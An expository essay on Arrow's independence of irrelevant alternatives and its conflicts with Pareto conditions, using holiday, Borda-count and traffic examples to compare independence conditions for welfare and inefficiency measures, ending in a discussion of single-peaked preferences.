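# Independence of irrelevant alternatives in welfare and inefficiency measurement, and its conflicts with Pareto criteria

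## Preferences, social rankings and the Pareto principles

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a condition on methods for combining several people's preferences into one group ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in a 1950 paper and then in his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951, second edition 1963). In Arrow's version, the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how its members rank those two, not on their opinion of any third option. Together with the Pareto principle, which requires the group's ranking to match its members' rankings wherever they all agree, IIA rules out almost every way of building a group ranking. Most usable measures of welfare or inefficiency do not fully satisfy IIA.

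A welfare measure ranks options for a group, for instance one tax schedule above another. An inefficiency measure also gives each option a number, which is zero for the best one available and larger the further an option falls short of it. For example, Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, cite a well-known result that in a large class of road networks, when every driver picks the route that suits them, total driving time is at most 4/3 of the lowest total possible. That figure makes sense because minutes are a common unit for all drivers and zero minutes is a natural starting point. Voting and the allocation of school places have no such unit or starting point. A ranking is also not enough to determine the numbers, since scores of 0, 1 and 2 put three options in the same order as scores of 0, 1 and 50 but differ greatly on how bad the worst one is.

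### Options, profiles and social rankings

An *option* is one of the things being compared, such as a policy, an allocation or the outcome of a game, and the *option set* X contains all the options in a given problem. Many authors call options "alternatives", which gives the condition its name. In welfare economics the options are often whole states of a society. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) describes such a state as including who holds which goods, how much each person works, what resources go into each kind of production, and collective activities such as "the erection of statues to famous men".

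Each person ranks the options, with ties allowed. "Person i finds x at least as good as y" is usually written x Rᵢ y. If x Rᵢ y holds and y Rᵢ x does not, person i strictly prefers x; if both hold, person i is indifferent. A ranking must cover every pair and be transitive, meaning that anyone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z. The ranking does not show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another, but it can reflect more than self-interest. Arrow distinguishes people's tastes, which concern their own consumption, from their values, which include their views on fairness, and he wants to combine the rankings based on values.

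A *profile* is a list of everyone's rankings, one per person. Even with three people and three options there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles, because each person can rank the options in 13 ways if ties count (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Arrow was looking for a rule that takes any profile and returns a *social ranking*, an ordering of the options from better to worse for the group. He called this rule a social welfare function, written f in the formulas below. The rule has to handle profiles that may never occur because, in his set-up, society picks the rule before it knows what people want.

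The social ranking must also be transitive, and transitive individual rankings do not guarantee this. For example, person 1 may rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, while person 2 ranks them B, C, A and person 3 ranks them C, A, B. In majority votes on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. These results are not transitive, so they do not give the group a ranking.

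### The Pareto conditions

Three conditions are named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and authors do not always make clear which one they mean.

- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, x is socially better than y.
- *Strong Pareto*: if everyone finds x at least as good as y, and at least one person strictly prefers x, then x is socially better than y.
- *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is indifferent between x and y, so is society.

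Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto, while Pareto indifference is a separate requirement. Gonczarowski and Segev combine strong Pareto and Pareto indifference in one axiom for inefficiency measures. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, x must have no higher inefficiency than y, and strictly lower inefficiency if anyone strictly prefers x. When everyone is indifferent, the axiom applies in both directions, so x and y must have equal inefficiency.

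Few people reject weak Pareto. Arrow thought one could dispute it only on a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. In his 1950 paper he derived it from three other conditions, including independence, rather than assuming it.

The Pareto principles are limited because they often rank few pairs of options. Suppose Ruth and Tom have to spend a week together at the coast, in the hills, in a city or at home. Ruth's order is coast, city, home, hills. Tom's is hills, city, home, coast. Both prefer the city to home, so weak Pareto ranks that pair. They disagree on the other five pairs, so none of the Pareto conditions applies to them. When two selfish people divide a fixed sum of money, the principles rank no pair of divisions, because whatever one person gains the other loses.

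Much of welfare economics nonetheless relied on Pareto comparisons from the 1940s onwards. Amartya Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, objects that they leave out distribution altogether, because any question of distribution involves a conflict of interests. Arrow gives the example of a tax on a single good. Under the usual assumptions, abolishing the tax and redistributing income suitably can make everyone better off. But many different redistributions would do that, each favouring different people, and society needs some way to choose between them before it can act. Arrow adds that there is no reason to consider only changes that harm nobody, unless one thinks the status quo has a moral claim of its own.

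### Lotteries and utility numbers

Rankings of the four holidays do not show whether Ruth likes the city nearly as much as the coast or only a little more than the hills. Her attitude to risk does. A *lottery* yields each option with a stated probability, say the coast with probability 0.4 and the hills with probability 0.6. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions of consistency, one can assign a number to each option so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are the person's *vNM utilities*. (One of the consistency conditions is also called "independence". It concerns a single person's choices under risk and is a different thing from Arrow's condition.)

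Suppose Ruth and Tom have these utilities:

| Option | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 0 |
| Hills | 0 | 10 |
| City | 4 | 4 |
| Home | 2 | 2 |

Ruth's 4 for the city means only that she is indifferent between a certain week in the city and a 40% chance of the coast with a 60% chance of the hills. Multiplying her numbers by 3 and adding 7 gives 37 for the coast, 7 for the hills and 19 for the city. Since 0.4 × 37 + 0.6 × 7 = 19, the new numbers describe exactly the same preferences. The same holds whenever a person's utility u is replaced by a + bu, for any number a and any positive b. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. The ratios between one person's own utility differences stay fixed, so for Ruth the city is always four tenths of the way from the hills to the coast.

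This freedom causes a problem when someone adds utilities across people. With the numbers in the table, the coast and the hills tie at a total of 10. Multiplying Ruth's utilities by 3 puts the coast ahead by 30 to 10, and multiplying Tom's by 3 instead puts the hills ahead by the same margin, although neither person's preferences have changed.

An arbitrary zero matters less for rankings, because adding a constant to Ruth's utilities raises the total of every option equally. But it matters a good deal for an inefficiency measure. If the city has a total of 8 and the best possible total is 10, it looks 80% efficient, but adding 90 to all of Ruth's utilities changes its score to 98 out of 100. Gonczarowski and Segev make this point against the older view, which they quote from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that only the arbitrary unit causes problems in practice.

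### Dominated options and the Pareto frontier

An option is *dominated* if some other option or lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options and lotteries that are not dominated.

Home is dominated, because Ruth and Tom both prefer the city. No other single option dominates the city, since Tom prefers it to the coast and Ruth prefers it to the hills. But a coin toss between the coast and the hills gives each of them an expected utility of 5, compared with 4 from the city, so the city is dominated too. The frontier therefore consists of the coast, the hills and the lotteries between them.

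If the city's utility is instead 7 for both people, their rankings of the four holidays stay the same, but the city is now on the frontier, since no lottery over the other options gives both of them 7 or more. Finding the frontier therefore requires their preferences over lotteries, not just their rankings of the options. The choice of zero and unit for each person's utility doesn't matter, because shifting or stretching Ruth's numbers never changes which lotteries she prefers. Gonczarowski and Segev note that the frontier contains exactly those options and lotteries that would have the highest total utility under some choice of units for each person. With its original utility of 4, the city would not have the highest total under any choice of units.

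An option can be on the Pareto frontier and still be bad. The coast is on the frontier even though it is the worst week Tom could have. In the traffic case, sending one driver down an empty road and everybody else down the other can also be undominated, because any change would make the lone driver worse off, yet total driving time is enormous. Inefficiency measures therefore also have to grade the options on the frontier, and the Pareto conditions don't help with that.

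### Arrow's independence

Arrow's condition concerns what happens to the social ranking when people's preferences change. Take two profiles in which every person ranks x and y the same way, however much their views on other options may differ. Then the social ranking of x and y must be the same in both. In the notation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, with "|{x,y}" for the part of a ranking or profile that concerns only x and y:

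For all options x and y, and all profiles ⟨Rᵢ⟩ and ⟨R\*ᵢ⟩: if ⟨Rᵢ⟩|{x,y} = ⟨R\*ᵢ⟩|{x,y}, then f⟨Rᵢ⟩|{x,y} = f⟨R\*ᵢ⟩|{x,y}.

In 1950 and 1951, Arrow stated the condition in terms of the choice society makes from any set S of available options. If everyone's ranking within S stays the same, the choice must stay the same too. For a rule that always yields a complete and transitive ranking, this is equivalent to the pairwise version. Applying Arrow's condition to sets of two options gives the pairwise version, and the social rankings of pairs determine the choice from any larger set. Other authors have used the name IIA for conditions that differ from both.

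The three-person circle shows how the condition works. The rankings there were A, B, C for person 1, B, C, A for person 2 and C, A, B for person 3. Compare a second profile in which person 1 ranks the options B, A, C, person 2 ranks them C, A, B and person 3 ranks them B, C, A. In both profiles person 1 prefers A to C while persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so independence requires society to rank A and C the same way in both, though it does not determine what that ranking is. A rule that meets Arrow's condition cannot take into account that person 1 puts B between A and C only in the first profile, even though this may be a sign of a stronger preference for A over C there.

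In the second edition of his book, Arrow defended independence on the grounds that welfare judgments should rest on observable behaviour, and nobody can observe preferences over options that society does not have. This argument gives some reason not to ask voters about imaginary candidates, but it does not justify the whole condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the political scientist Gerry Mackie, based on the American presidential election of 2000. Under independence, the social ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush cannot depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though Nader was on the ballot and voters' preferences about him were as observable as any others.

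### Why Arrow excluded comparisons between people

The five unranked holiday pairs would be much easier to rank if one could say that Ruth's gain from the coast is twice Tom's loss. Utilitarian economists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries made such comparisons, ranking policies by the sum of everyone's utility. According to Sen, the practice lost its standing in the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others, influenced by logical positivism, persuaded economists that comparing different people's utilities had no scientific basis.

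*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) traces the argument to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who supposed that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. If it were more sensitive in the same proportion to everything, its owner would make the same choices, and no observer could detect the difference. The freedom to rescale vNM utility is the same point in mathematical form. Arrow accepted the conclusion, writing in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and dropped strength of preference altogether. Even if one could measure how strongly each person prefers x to y, he saw no meaningful way to weigh one person's strength of feeling against another's.

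Many later writers think this went too far. List accepts that behaviour alone cannot settle comparisons of utility between people, but argues that one can still make them by adding an assumption, for instance that some observable sign corresponds to the same utility in everyone. Sen points out that rough comparisons are often enough. Hardly anyone doubts that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost.

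Arrow was right on the narrower point that strength of preference is useless without comparability. Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains when rankings are replaced by utilities that carry strength of preference but cannot be compared across people. Knowing who is worse off than whom, even without knowing by how much, is enough to remove it. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, therefore regard richer information about well-being as the most promising way out.

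Anyone unwilling to make such comparisons has to build a common scale for Ruth and Tom from their preferences. One could count how many options each of them ranks below the city and below the coast, or measure each person's utilities against the best and worst weeks on offer. Either method ranks the city against the coast partly by what Ruth and Tom think of the hills and of staying at home, which is information Arrow's independence excludes. A measure has to use some information about people beyond their rankings of the two options, so we have to decide which information it should use and how much of independence is worth giving up to get it.

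## Stating which independence condition a measure must meet

Economists and political scientists use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) for several different conditions. Some concern changes in people's preferences, and others concern the removal of options. A measure can meet one condition and violate another, so the claim that it "violates IIA" is unclear until the reader knows which condition is meant. The Borda count, a voting method, can violate both kinds.

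### Changing opinions

In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, each option earns points for its place in every ranking, and the option with the most points wins. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the method in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four options, where first place in a ranking earns 4 points, second place 3, third place 2 and last place 1.

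| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | ABCD | BACD | BACD | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 |
| Second profile | ACDB | BACD | BACD | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |

Under the Borda count, B wins in the first profile and A wins in the second. The only difference is that voter 1 has moved B from second place to last. Voter 1 prefers A to B in both profiles, and the other two voters prefer B to A in both. Arrow's independence therefore requires the same social ranking of A and B in both profiles, so the Borda count violates it. The set of options is the same in both profiles.

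Arrow's original version concerns choices from a set S of available options. It also compares two profiles and keeps S the same. If C(S) is the choice in one profile and C\*(S) is the choice in the other, the condition requires that C(S) = C\*(S) whenever ⟨Rᵢ⟩|S = ⟨R\*ᵢ⟩|S, that is, whenever each individual ranks the options in S the same way in both profiles. This is equivalent to the pairwise version if society always picks the top of a single ranking, but some methods do not work that way.

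A small slip in wording makes Arrow's independence condition much stricter. The condition applies when each person's ranking of a pair, including any indifference, is the same in two profiles. Some statements of it, such as the one in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Experimental Tests of Preference Aggregation* (Davies, 2010), require only that the same people find x at least as good as y in both profiles, which treats people who are indifferent the same as people who strictly prefer x.

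The looser wording conflicts with strong Pareto even when there are only two options. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between x and y while Tom prefers y. Strong Pareto ranks y strictly above x. If Ruth then comes to prefer x, she still finds x at least as good as y and Tom still does not, so the loose condition keeps y strictly above x. Now suppose instead that Tom starts out indifferent and Ruth prefers x, so strong Pareto ranks x strictly above y. If Tom then comes to prefer y, he still finds y at least as good as x and Ruth still does not, so the loose condition keeps x strictly above y. In both cases Ruth ends up preferring x and Tom ends up preferring y, so the two conditions together require contradictory rankings for the same preferences.

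### Removing options

Stability under removal concerns what happens when an option is deleted and everyone's preferences stay fixed. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA, with 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2, so B wins. If C withdraws, first place earns 1 point and second place 0, and A wins by 3 to 2. Removing the lowest-scoring option reversed the result even though no voter's preferences changed. John Nash's condition on bargaining and the conditions that Sen labelled alpha and beta are versions of stability under removal for choices.

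The count above recalculates the points after C is removed. Another method is to keep the original scores and cross out C, in which case B still wins by 7 to 6. With this second method, removing an option never reverses the order of the others, because each keeps its score. But voters' opinions about an absent option still affect the result. If the two BCA voters had ranked the options BAC instead, A would have beaten B by 8 points to 7, although all five voters would still rank A and B as before.

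So the Borda count breaks stability under removal only if someone recalculates the points after removing options. It then meets Arrow's choice version, because the choice from S uses only people's rankings within S. With the original points, it is stable under removal but breaks the choice version. The name "Borda count" therefore does not settle which condition a measure breaks.

A rule can meet Arrow's independence without being stable under removal. Salles (2022), in *The possibility of generalized social choice functions*, uses a rule that chooses every option except those that everyone ranks below some other available option. Leaving lotteries aside, the rule would choose the coast, the hills and the city for Ruth and Tom, because both prefer the city to staying home. If the city becomes unavailable, the rule chooses the coast, the hills and home, although neither of them likes home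 any better than before. The rule still meets Arrow's independence, because whether one option rules out another depends only on how people rank those two.

Stability under removal guarantees Arrow's independence if the rule uses only people's rankings of the options that remain. If removal never alters a comparison, society must rank x and y on their own as it did on the full list. With only those two options left, the rule can use only how people rank x against y, so Arrow's independence follows. Any such rule that violates Arrow's independence must therefore violate stability under removal for some profile. A rule that also uses rankings of removed options can be stable without being independent in Arrow's sense, as the Borda count is when it keeps the points from the full list.

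Salles disputes this, but his counterexample fails. It is a rule that follows voter 1 unless all the other voters have exactly the reverse ranking, in which case it follows them. Removing options can create such a reversal. Suppose voter 1 ranks the options ABC, voter 2 CBA and voter 3 BCA. Voter 3's ranking is not the reverse of voter 1's, so the rule chooses A. If C is removed, voters 2 and 3 both rank B above A, the reverse of voter 1's ranking, so the rule chooses B.

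### The candidate who dies

Much of the confusion goes back to an example in Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values*, in which a candidate dies after everyone has submitted a ranking. Arrow wrote that society should surely strike the dead candidate's name from every list and decide using only "the orderings of the remaining names". He immediately restated this as his choice version of independence, a condition on two sets of individual rankings that agree about the remaining candidates.

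The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken one condition for another. In Arrow's example, an option disappears while voters keep the same preferences, so there is only one preference profile, whereas his condition concerns two different profiles. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, likewise says that the condition is not about whether a candidate is in the race.

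Arrow's other illustration supports the charge. Two voters rank four options in the order x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. In a Borda count with 4 points for first place, x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y is deleted, first place is worth 3 points, and x and z tie on 7. This violates stability under removal, though Arrow offered it as a violation of independence. As Salles points out, Arrow's framework cannot express the example, because his social welfare functions take rankings of one fixed option set.

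In 1991 Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow against the charge of confusion, arguing that he had in mind a further requirement that his framework was too simple to state. A natural way to spell it out is to require the same choice among the remaining candidates whether the ballots list an unavailable candidate or never listed that candidate. Arrow's choice version then follows. If each voter ranks the remaining candidates the same way in two profiles, deleting the unavailable candidate turns both profiles into the same set of ballots, so both must lead to the same choice. Late in life Arrow said something close to this in an interview that Salles quotes, holding that the outcome should be the same whether a losing candidate drops out or never ran.

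This defence makes sense of the story, but it supports a weaker condition than Arrow's theorem needs. A Borda count that recalculates the points after the candidate's death meets that weaker condition, because it gives the same result as ballots without that candidate. Arrow excluded this method by also requiring all of society's choices to come from a single transitive ranking. Even if the story persuades someone to ignore a dead candidate, it does not yet give them a reason to ignore a living one when comparing two others.

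Paramesh Ray tried to sort out the terminology in a short 1973 paper. He considered Arrow's condition, one by the economists Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak, and one by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Radner and Marschak's is a removal condition on the choices of a single decision-maker. Luce's requires that the odds of someone picking x rather than y stay the same whatever else is on offer. According to Salles, the paper went largely unnoticed, and readers still need to check which condition each author means. For example, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, Grofman shows that a voting scheme satisfies "independence of irrelevant alternatives" by deleting options and finding the same winner, which is stability under removal.

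Any removal condition assumes that people's preferences stay the same when an option is removed. Blin adapts an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders steak rather than spaghetti because it is the safer choice. The diner then hears that the restaurant also serves lobster, takes this as a sign of good cooking, and orders spaghetti instead. The news has changed what the diner expects of the spaghetti, so switching is not inconsistent. Similarly, people may judge a modest reform differently once they know that the government is considering a radical one.

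### Whether to require Arrow's independence

Arrow's argument from observability supports only part of his condition, as the example of Ralph Nader showed. Hansson objected that the argument concerns one given set of available options, whereas the condition applies to every subset at once. Mackie traces the problem to two meanings of "irrelevant". Abraham Lincoln was irrelevant to the 2000 election because he was not a candidate, while Nader was irrelevant to the comparison of Gore and Bush only in that he was neither of them.

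Mackie (2003), in *Is democracy meaningless?*, also points out that Arrow excluded strength of preference by admitting only rankings, not through the independence condition, as many people think. Independence goes further and forbids some uses of the rankings themselves. According to Davies, by 1967 Arrow thought the condition stricter than desirable but useful in practice, because it spares society from gathering endless information about options it cannot have. That is a good reason for ignoring unavailable options, but the choice version of the condition, applied to the actual option set, would be enough to allow society to ignore them.

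Blin thinks the best argument for independence is that it protects against strategic voting. In the first Borda example, voter 1 might truly rank the options ABCD but report ACDB to get A elected. Condorcet criticised Borda's method for this in the eighteenth century, and Borda is said to have replied that he meant it only for honest people. Blin's case rests on a theorem, proved by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite in the 1970s, that with three or more options, dictatorship is the only voting procedure under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Satterthwaite also showed that procedures immune to misreporting correspond one to one with the social ranking rules that satisfy Pareto and Arrow's independence.

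The correspondence between independence and resistance to manipulation does not help much, because the only rules it links are dictatorships. Requiring independence therefore cannot produce a usable voting rule that is fully safe from manipulation. Some rules are harder to manipulate than others, and the Borda count is relatively easy to manipulate, so the manipulation argument for independence has some force for elections and for systems that assign school places from reported preferences. It has much less force when an analyst estimates preferences from last year's purchases, which people made before anyone knew the data would be used in a welfare measure.

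A third argument is about spoilers. Suppose seven people each vote for their favourite, and three rank the candidates ABC, two BCA and two CBA. A wins with three votes. If C had not stood, C's two supporters would have voted for B, who would have won by 4 to 3. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, agrees that Arrow's independence prevents such vote-splitting but argues that it is stronger than this requires. Arrow's condition also stops a rule from responding to how strongly voters feel, so Maskin proposes a modified version that allows a rule to do so.

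Arrow wrote in 1952 that the main case for independence was "its direct appeal to intuition". Davies and three co-authors tested this by showing people small sets of rankings and asking which option the group should choose. In one case, three voters preferred X to Y and two preferred Y to X, and 34 of 35 respondents chose X. Other respondents saw the same five voters with a third option Z added, as in the profile on the left below, and 38 of 39 chose Y. With Z placed as on the right, 41 of 44 chose X.

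| Voter | Z added, most chose Y | Z moved, most chose X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZXY | XZY |
| 2 | XYZ | XZY |
| 3 | XYZ | XYZ |
| 4 | YZX | ZYX |
| 5 | YZX | YXZ |

Voters 1 to 3 prefer X to Y in both profiles, and voters 4 and 5 prefer Y to X in both, so the respondents' switch from Y to X breaks Arrow's independence. The respondents followed the Borda count, which gives Y 6 points and X 5 in the left profile, and X 7 points and Y 4 in the right. When the same respondents judged several profiles, 92% of them broke Arrow's independence. Members of the Public Choice Society, who study such questions professionally, answered the same way.

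The results depend on presentation. When the researchers showed the left-hand profile as a list of pairwise preferences, 55 of 100 people chose X. Seeing a complete ranking may have prompted respondents to count positions. The surveys undermine Arrow's appeal to intuition, but they can't show that people's intuitions are right.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, gives a more fundamental argument against independence. What matters for welfare is what each option would be like for each person, and a ranking is only indirect evidence of that. Pearce imagines an observer who has to rank the options for a group and is unsure how each person would experience them. Each *state* is one complete account of everyone's experiences, and the observer considers at least one state possible for every profile. On learning the actual profile ρ, the observer discards the states that do not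 fit it and ranks each option a by

V(a | ρ) = Σ uₛ(a), summed over the states s that fit ρ,

where uₛ(a) is the value that the observer gives to option a in state s, weighted by how likely the state is.

If everyone prefers x to y, then uₛ(x) is greater than uₛ(y) in every state that fits the profile, since the observer respects unanimity. The total for x is then also greater, so the observer's rankings satisfy weak Pareto. The rankings cover every profile, and they are transitive because they come from numbers. If the observer also treats people symmetrically, nobody is a dictator. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule with all these properties satisfies his independence condition. The observer must therefore sometimes use people's opinions of a third option to compare x with y. Pearce concludes that the information Arrow excluded is valuable to any such observer and that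 ignoring it is irrational.

Pearce applies the same reasoning to the dead candidate. If the winner dies, how voters ranked the others against the winner is still evidence of how much they like the others. A friend of Pearce's supplied a biblical example. Two women claim a baby, and King Solomon proposes to cut it in half. Each woman would most like to have the baby herself. The one who would rather her rival raise it than have it die is presumably the mother, so Solomon gives it to her. If each woman's second and third preferences had been reversed, he would have given it to the other woman. Each woman's ranking of the two ways of awarding the baby is the same in both cases, so Solomon can decide only from how the women rank cutting it in half.

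Pearce's argument shows that third options carry information, but not how to interpret it. Sen has pointed out that several options may fall within a small gap in someone's preferences, while a large gap may contain none. If an analyst lists five near-identical versions of one tax reform, a Borda count will make the gap between the options ranked above and below it look larger. Using third options is therefore safer when the option set is fixed independently, as with the candidates in an election, than when the analyst chooses it.

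Saari argues in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* that Arrow's independence condition also prevents a rule from using the fact that each person's preferences are transitive. Three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce two-to-one majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. Three voters with intransitive preferences would produce the same majorities if two of them preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the third had the opposite preference on each pair. A rule that counts votes one pair at a time treats these two groups identically, so it is unsurprising that it can produce a cycle.

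Together, these objections make Arrow's independence a poor default for a welfare measure. But stability under removal is important to anyone whose list of options may change between reports.

### Testing a measure

An analyst can find out which condition a measure breaks by scoring two options, x and y, and then making one change at a time.

1. Keep the option set fixed and change people's opinions of a third option, leaving their opinions of x and y alone. If the order of x and y changes, the measure breaks Arrow's independence.
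2. Restore the original opinions and change how strongly people prefer x to y or y to x, without reversing anyone's preference. If the order changes, the measure breaks Arrow's independence as he stated it, in terms of rankings. It may still meet a version restated for utilities, in which the comparison depends only on people's utilities from x and y.
3. Restore the original opinions and delete a third option. Recalculate everything that the measure would recalculate, such as points, averages, or best and worst values. If the order changes, the measure breaks stability under removal.

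A single profile can show that a measure violates an independence condition, but not that it satisfies one. When looking for a violation, the best options to alter or delete are those that set the scale, such as somebody's favourite or the option with the highest total.

Suppose a measure ranks plans by the total driving time of two drivers, with shorter totals ranked higher. Plan x takes them 10 and 30 minutes, plan y takes 20 and 25, and plan z takes 15 each, so the totals are 40, 45 and 30. Changing the times under z or deleting z does not affect the order of x and y. But if y took the first driver 12 minutes, its total would be 37 and it would rank above x, although the first driver would still prefer x and the second y. Total time therefore violates Arrow's independence as he stated it but satisfies the version restated for minutes.

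The same test should cover an inefficiency measure's scores as well as its ranking. If the measure divides each plan's total by the lowest available total, plan x scores 40/30, or about 1.33. If plan z is removed, x scores 1 and looks perfectly efficient, even though neither driver's journey is shorter.

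## Checking whether independence and Pareto can both be kept

When there are only two options, Arrow's independence and the Pareto conditions are compatible, because there is no third option to ignore. Majority rule satisfies both. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, if nobody is indifferent between the two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always makes a winning or tied option win outright when another voter switches to it. To see why, consider a method that chose the option with two supporters out of five. Since it treats all voters alike and both options alike, it would have to choose the smaller side in every 3–2 split. If a voter then switched to the winning option, that option would have three supporters and would lose, which violates the third property.

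With three or more options, majority rule can produce a cycle, and Arrow proved that no other rule does better.

### Arrow's theorem

The theorem concerns rules that turn a profile into a social ranking. Arrow's conditions, in the form that is now standard, are these:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible profile.
- *Social ordering*: the rule always returns a transitive ranking of all the options, with ties allowed.
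- *Weak Pareto*: society follows every unanimous strict preference.
- *Arrow's independence*: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *No dictator*: there is no person whose strict preferences society shares on every pair in every profile.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

One way to prove this is to show that any rule with the first four properties has a dictator. A group is *decisive* for x over y if society ranks x strictly above y whenever all the group's members do, however others rank them. Brackets below mark each line that relies on Pareto or independence.

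Pareto makes the whole population decisive for every pair. The proof first shows that a group decisive for one pair is decisive for all pairs, then shrinks the decisive group until one person is left.

Suppose that in some profile everyone in group G strictly prefers x to y, everyone else strictly prefers y to x, and society ranks x above y. Let z be a third option, and consider any profile P in which the members of G prefer x to z. To find out how society ranks x and z in P, we can construct another profile, Q. In Q, the members of G rank x first, y second and z third, while everyone else ranks y first and keeps their ranking of x and z from P. Everyone puts any other options at the bottom.

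1. In the invented profile, society ranks x above y, because people split over x and y exactly as they did when G won (independence).
2. Society ranks y above z, because everyone does (Pareto).
3. So society ranks x above z, because the social ranking is transitive.
4. Everyone ranks x and z as in the profile we started from, so society ranks x above z there too (independence).

G is therefore decisive for x over z. A mirror-image argument, in which the members of G rank z, x, y and everyone else puts x last, shows that G is also decisive for z over y. It uses Pareto once, to place z above x, and independence at the same two points as before. Either option in the pair can therefore be replaced by a third, and repeating the replacement shows that a group that prevails on one pair against everyone else's opposition is decisive for every pair. For example, starting from x over y, G becomes decisive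 for x over z, then for y over z, then for y over x.

Now take a decisive group with at least two members and divide it into two parts, G₁ and G₂. Consider this profile:

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| G₁ | A, B, C |
| G₂ | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

This is the three-person example in which majority voting produces a cycle, with groups in place of persons. Everyone in G₁ and G₂ prefers B to C, so society ranks B above C. Society must also rank A against C. If it puts A above C, then G₁ has won against everyone else's opposition, since only G₁ prefers A to C. If it doesn't, C is at least as good as A, and because B is above C, B must be above A. Only G₂ prefers B to A, so in that case G₂ has won. Either way, a smaller group has won on one pair, and the previous argument, which uses Pareto and independence at the lines marked there, shows that it is decisive for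 all pairs.

Repeating the division must eventually leave a decisive group of one person, because the population is finite. That person is a dictator.

Lines 1 and 4 use independence to carry a result from one profile to another, so that we can use an invented profile to reach a conclusion about a real one. Line 4 fails for the Borda count. In the invented profile, the members of G rank y between x and z, which widens the gap in points between x and z, so the result does not carry back to the real profile.

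### Giving up one of the other conditions

The Borda count meets all the conditions except independence. It satisfies weak Pareto because, if everyone prefers x to y, x earns more points than y on every ballot.

Pairwise majority voting meets all the conditions except social ordering, because it can produce cycles. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, show that every rule that meets Arrow's other four conditions also produces a cycle for some profile, and that for some profile the cycle includes all the options. They define a cycle as a loop of "at least as good as" comparisons, at least one of which is strict. A cycle through all the options leaves no ranking to report, whereas a cycle among three options out of ten could still leave a fourth at the top.

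The philosopher Frederic Schick made a milder proposal, to require transitivity only of strict social preference. Indifference is not always transitive in ordinary life. In an example by Duncan Luce, a coffee drinker cannot taste one extra grain of sugar, but can easily tell the first cup in a long series from the last. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969, proved that this relaxation gains very little. Any rule that meets the remaining conditions is what Gibbard calls a "liberum veto oligarchy", in which a fixed group decides any issue on which its members agree, and society is indifferent wherever they are divided. Arrow's dictatorship is the case in which the group has only one member.

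At the other extreme, the oligarchy contains everybody. For Ruth and Tom, this ranks the city above home, since both prefer it, and ties every other pair of holidays, so the coast ties with both the city and home. A rule that treats people alike must have this form, because it can't make only some people oligarchs. It therefore never ranks one option strictly above another if anyone has the opposite strict preference. An analyst who uses it to compare policies with winners and losers gets only ties.

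Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces the impossibility mainly to independence together with "fixity", the requirement that all of society's choices come from one social preference relation that does not depend on which options are available. Each of the two versions of the Borda count satisfies one requirement and violates the other. Gibbard argues that Arrow's case for independence undermines fixity. That seems right, because if only opinions about available options should count, the evidence for comparing x with y can change when a third option disappears, and it would be odd to insist that the comparison never change with it.

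### Knowing something about preferences in advance

A rule needs to handle every profile only if every profile could arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa bear ranks hot, warm, cold. Mama bear ranks cold, warm, hot, and Baby bear ranks warm, hot, cold. Each bear has a favourite temperature and, moving away from it in either direction, likes each temperature less than the one before. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same scale, majority voting yields a transitive ranking with the median voter's favourite on top. Here the median voter is Baby bear, and the majority ranking is the same as Baby bear's.

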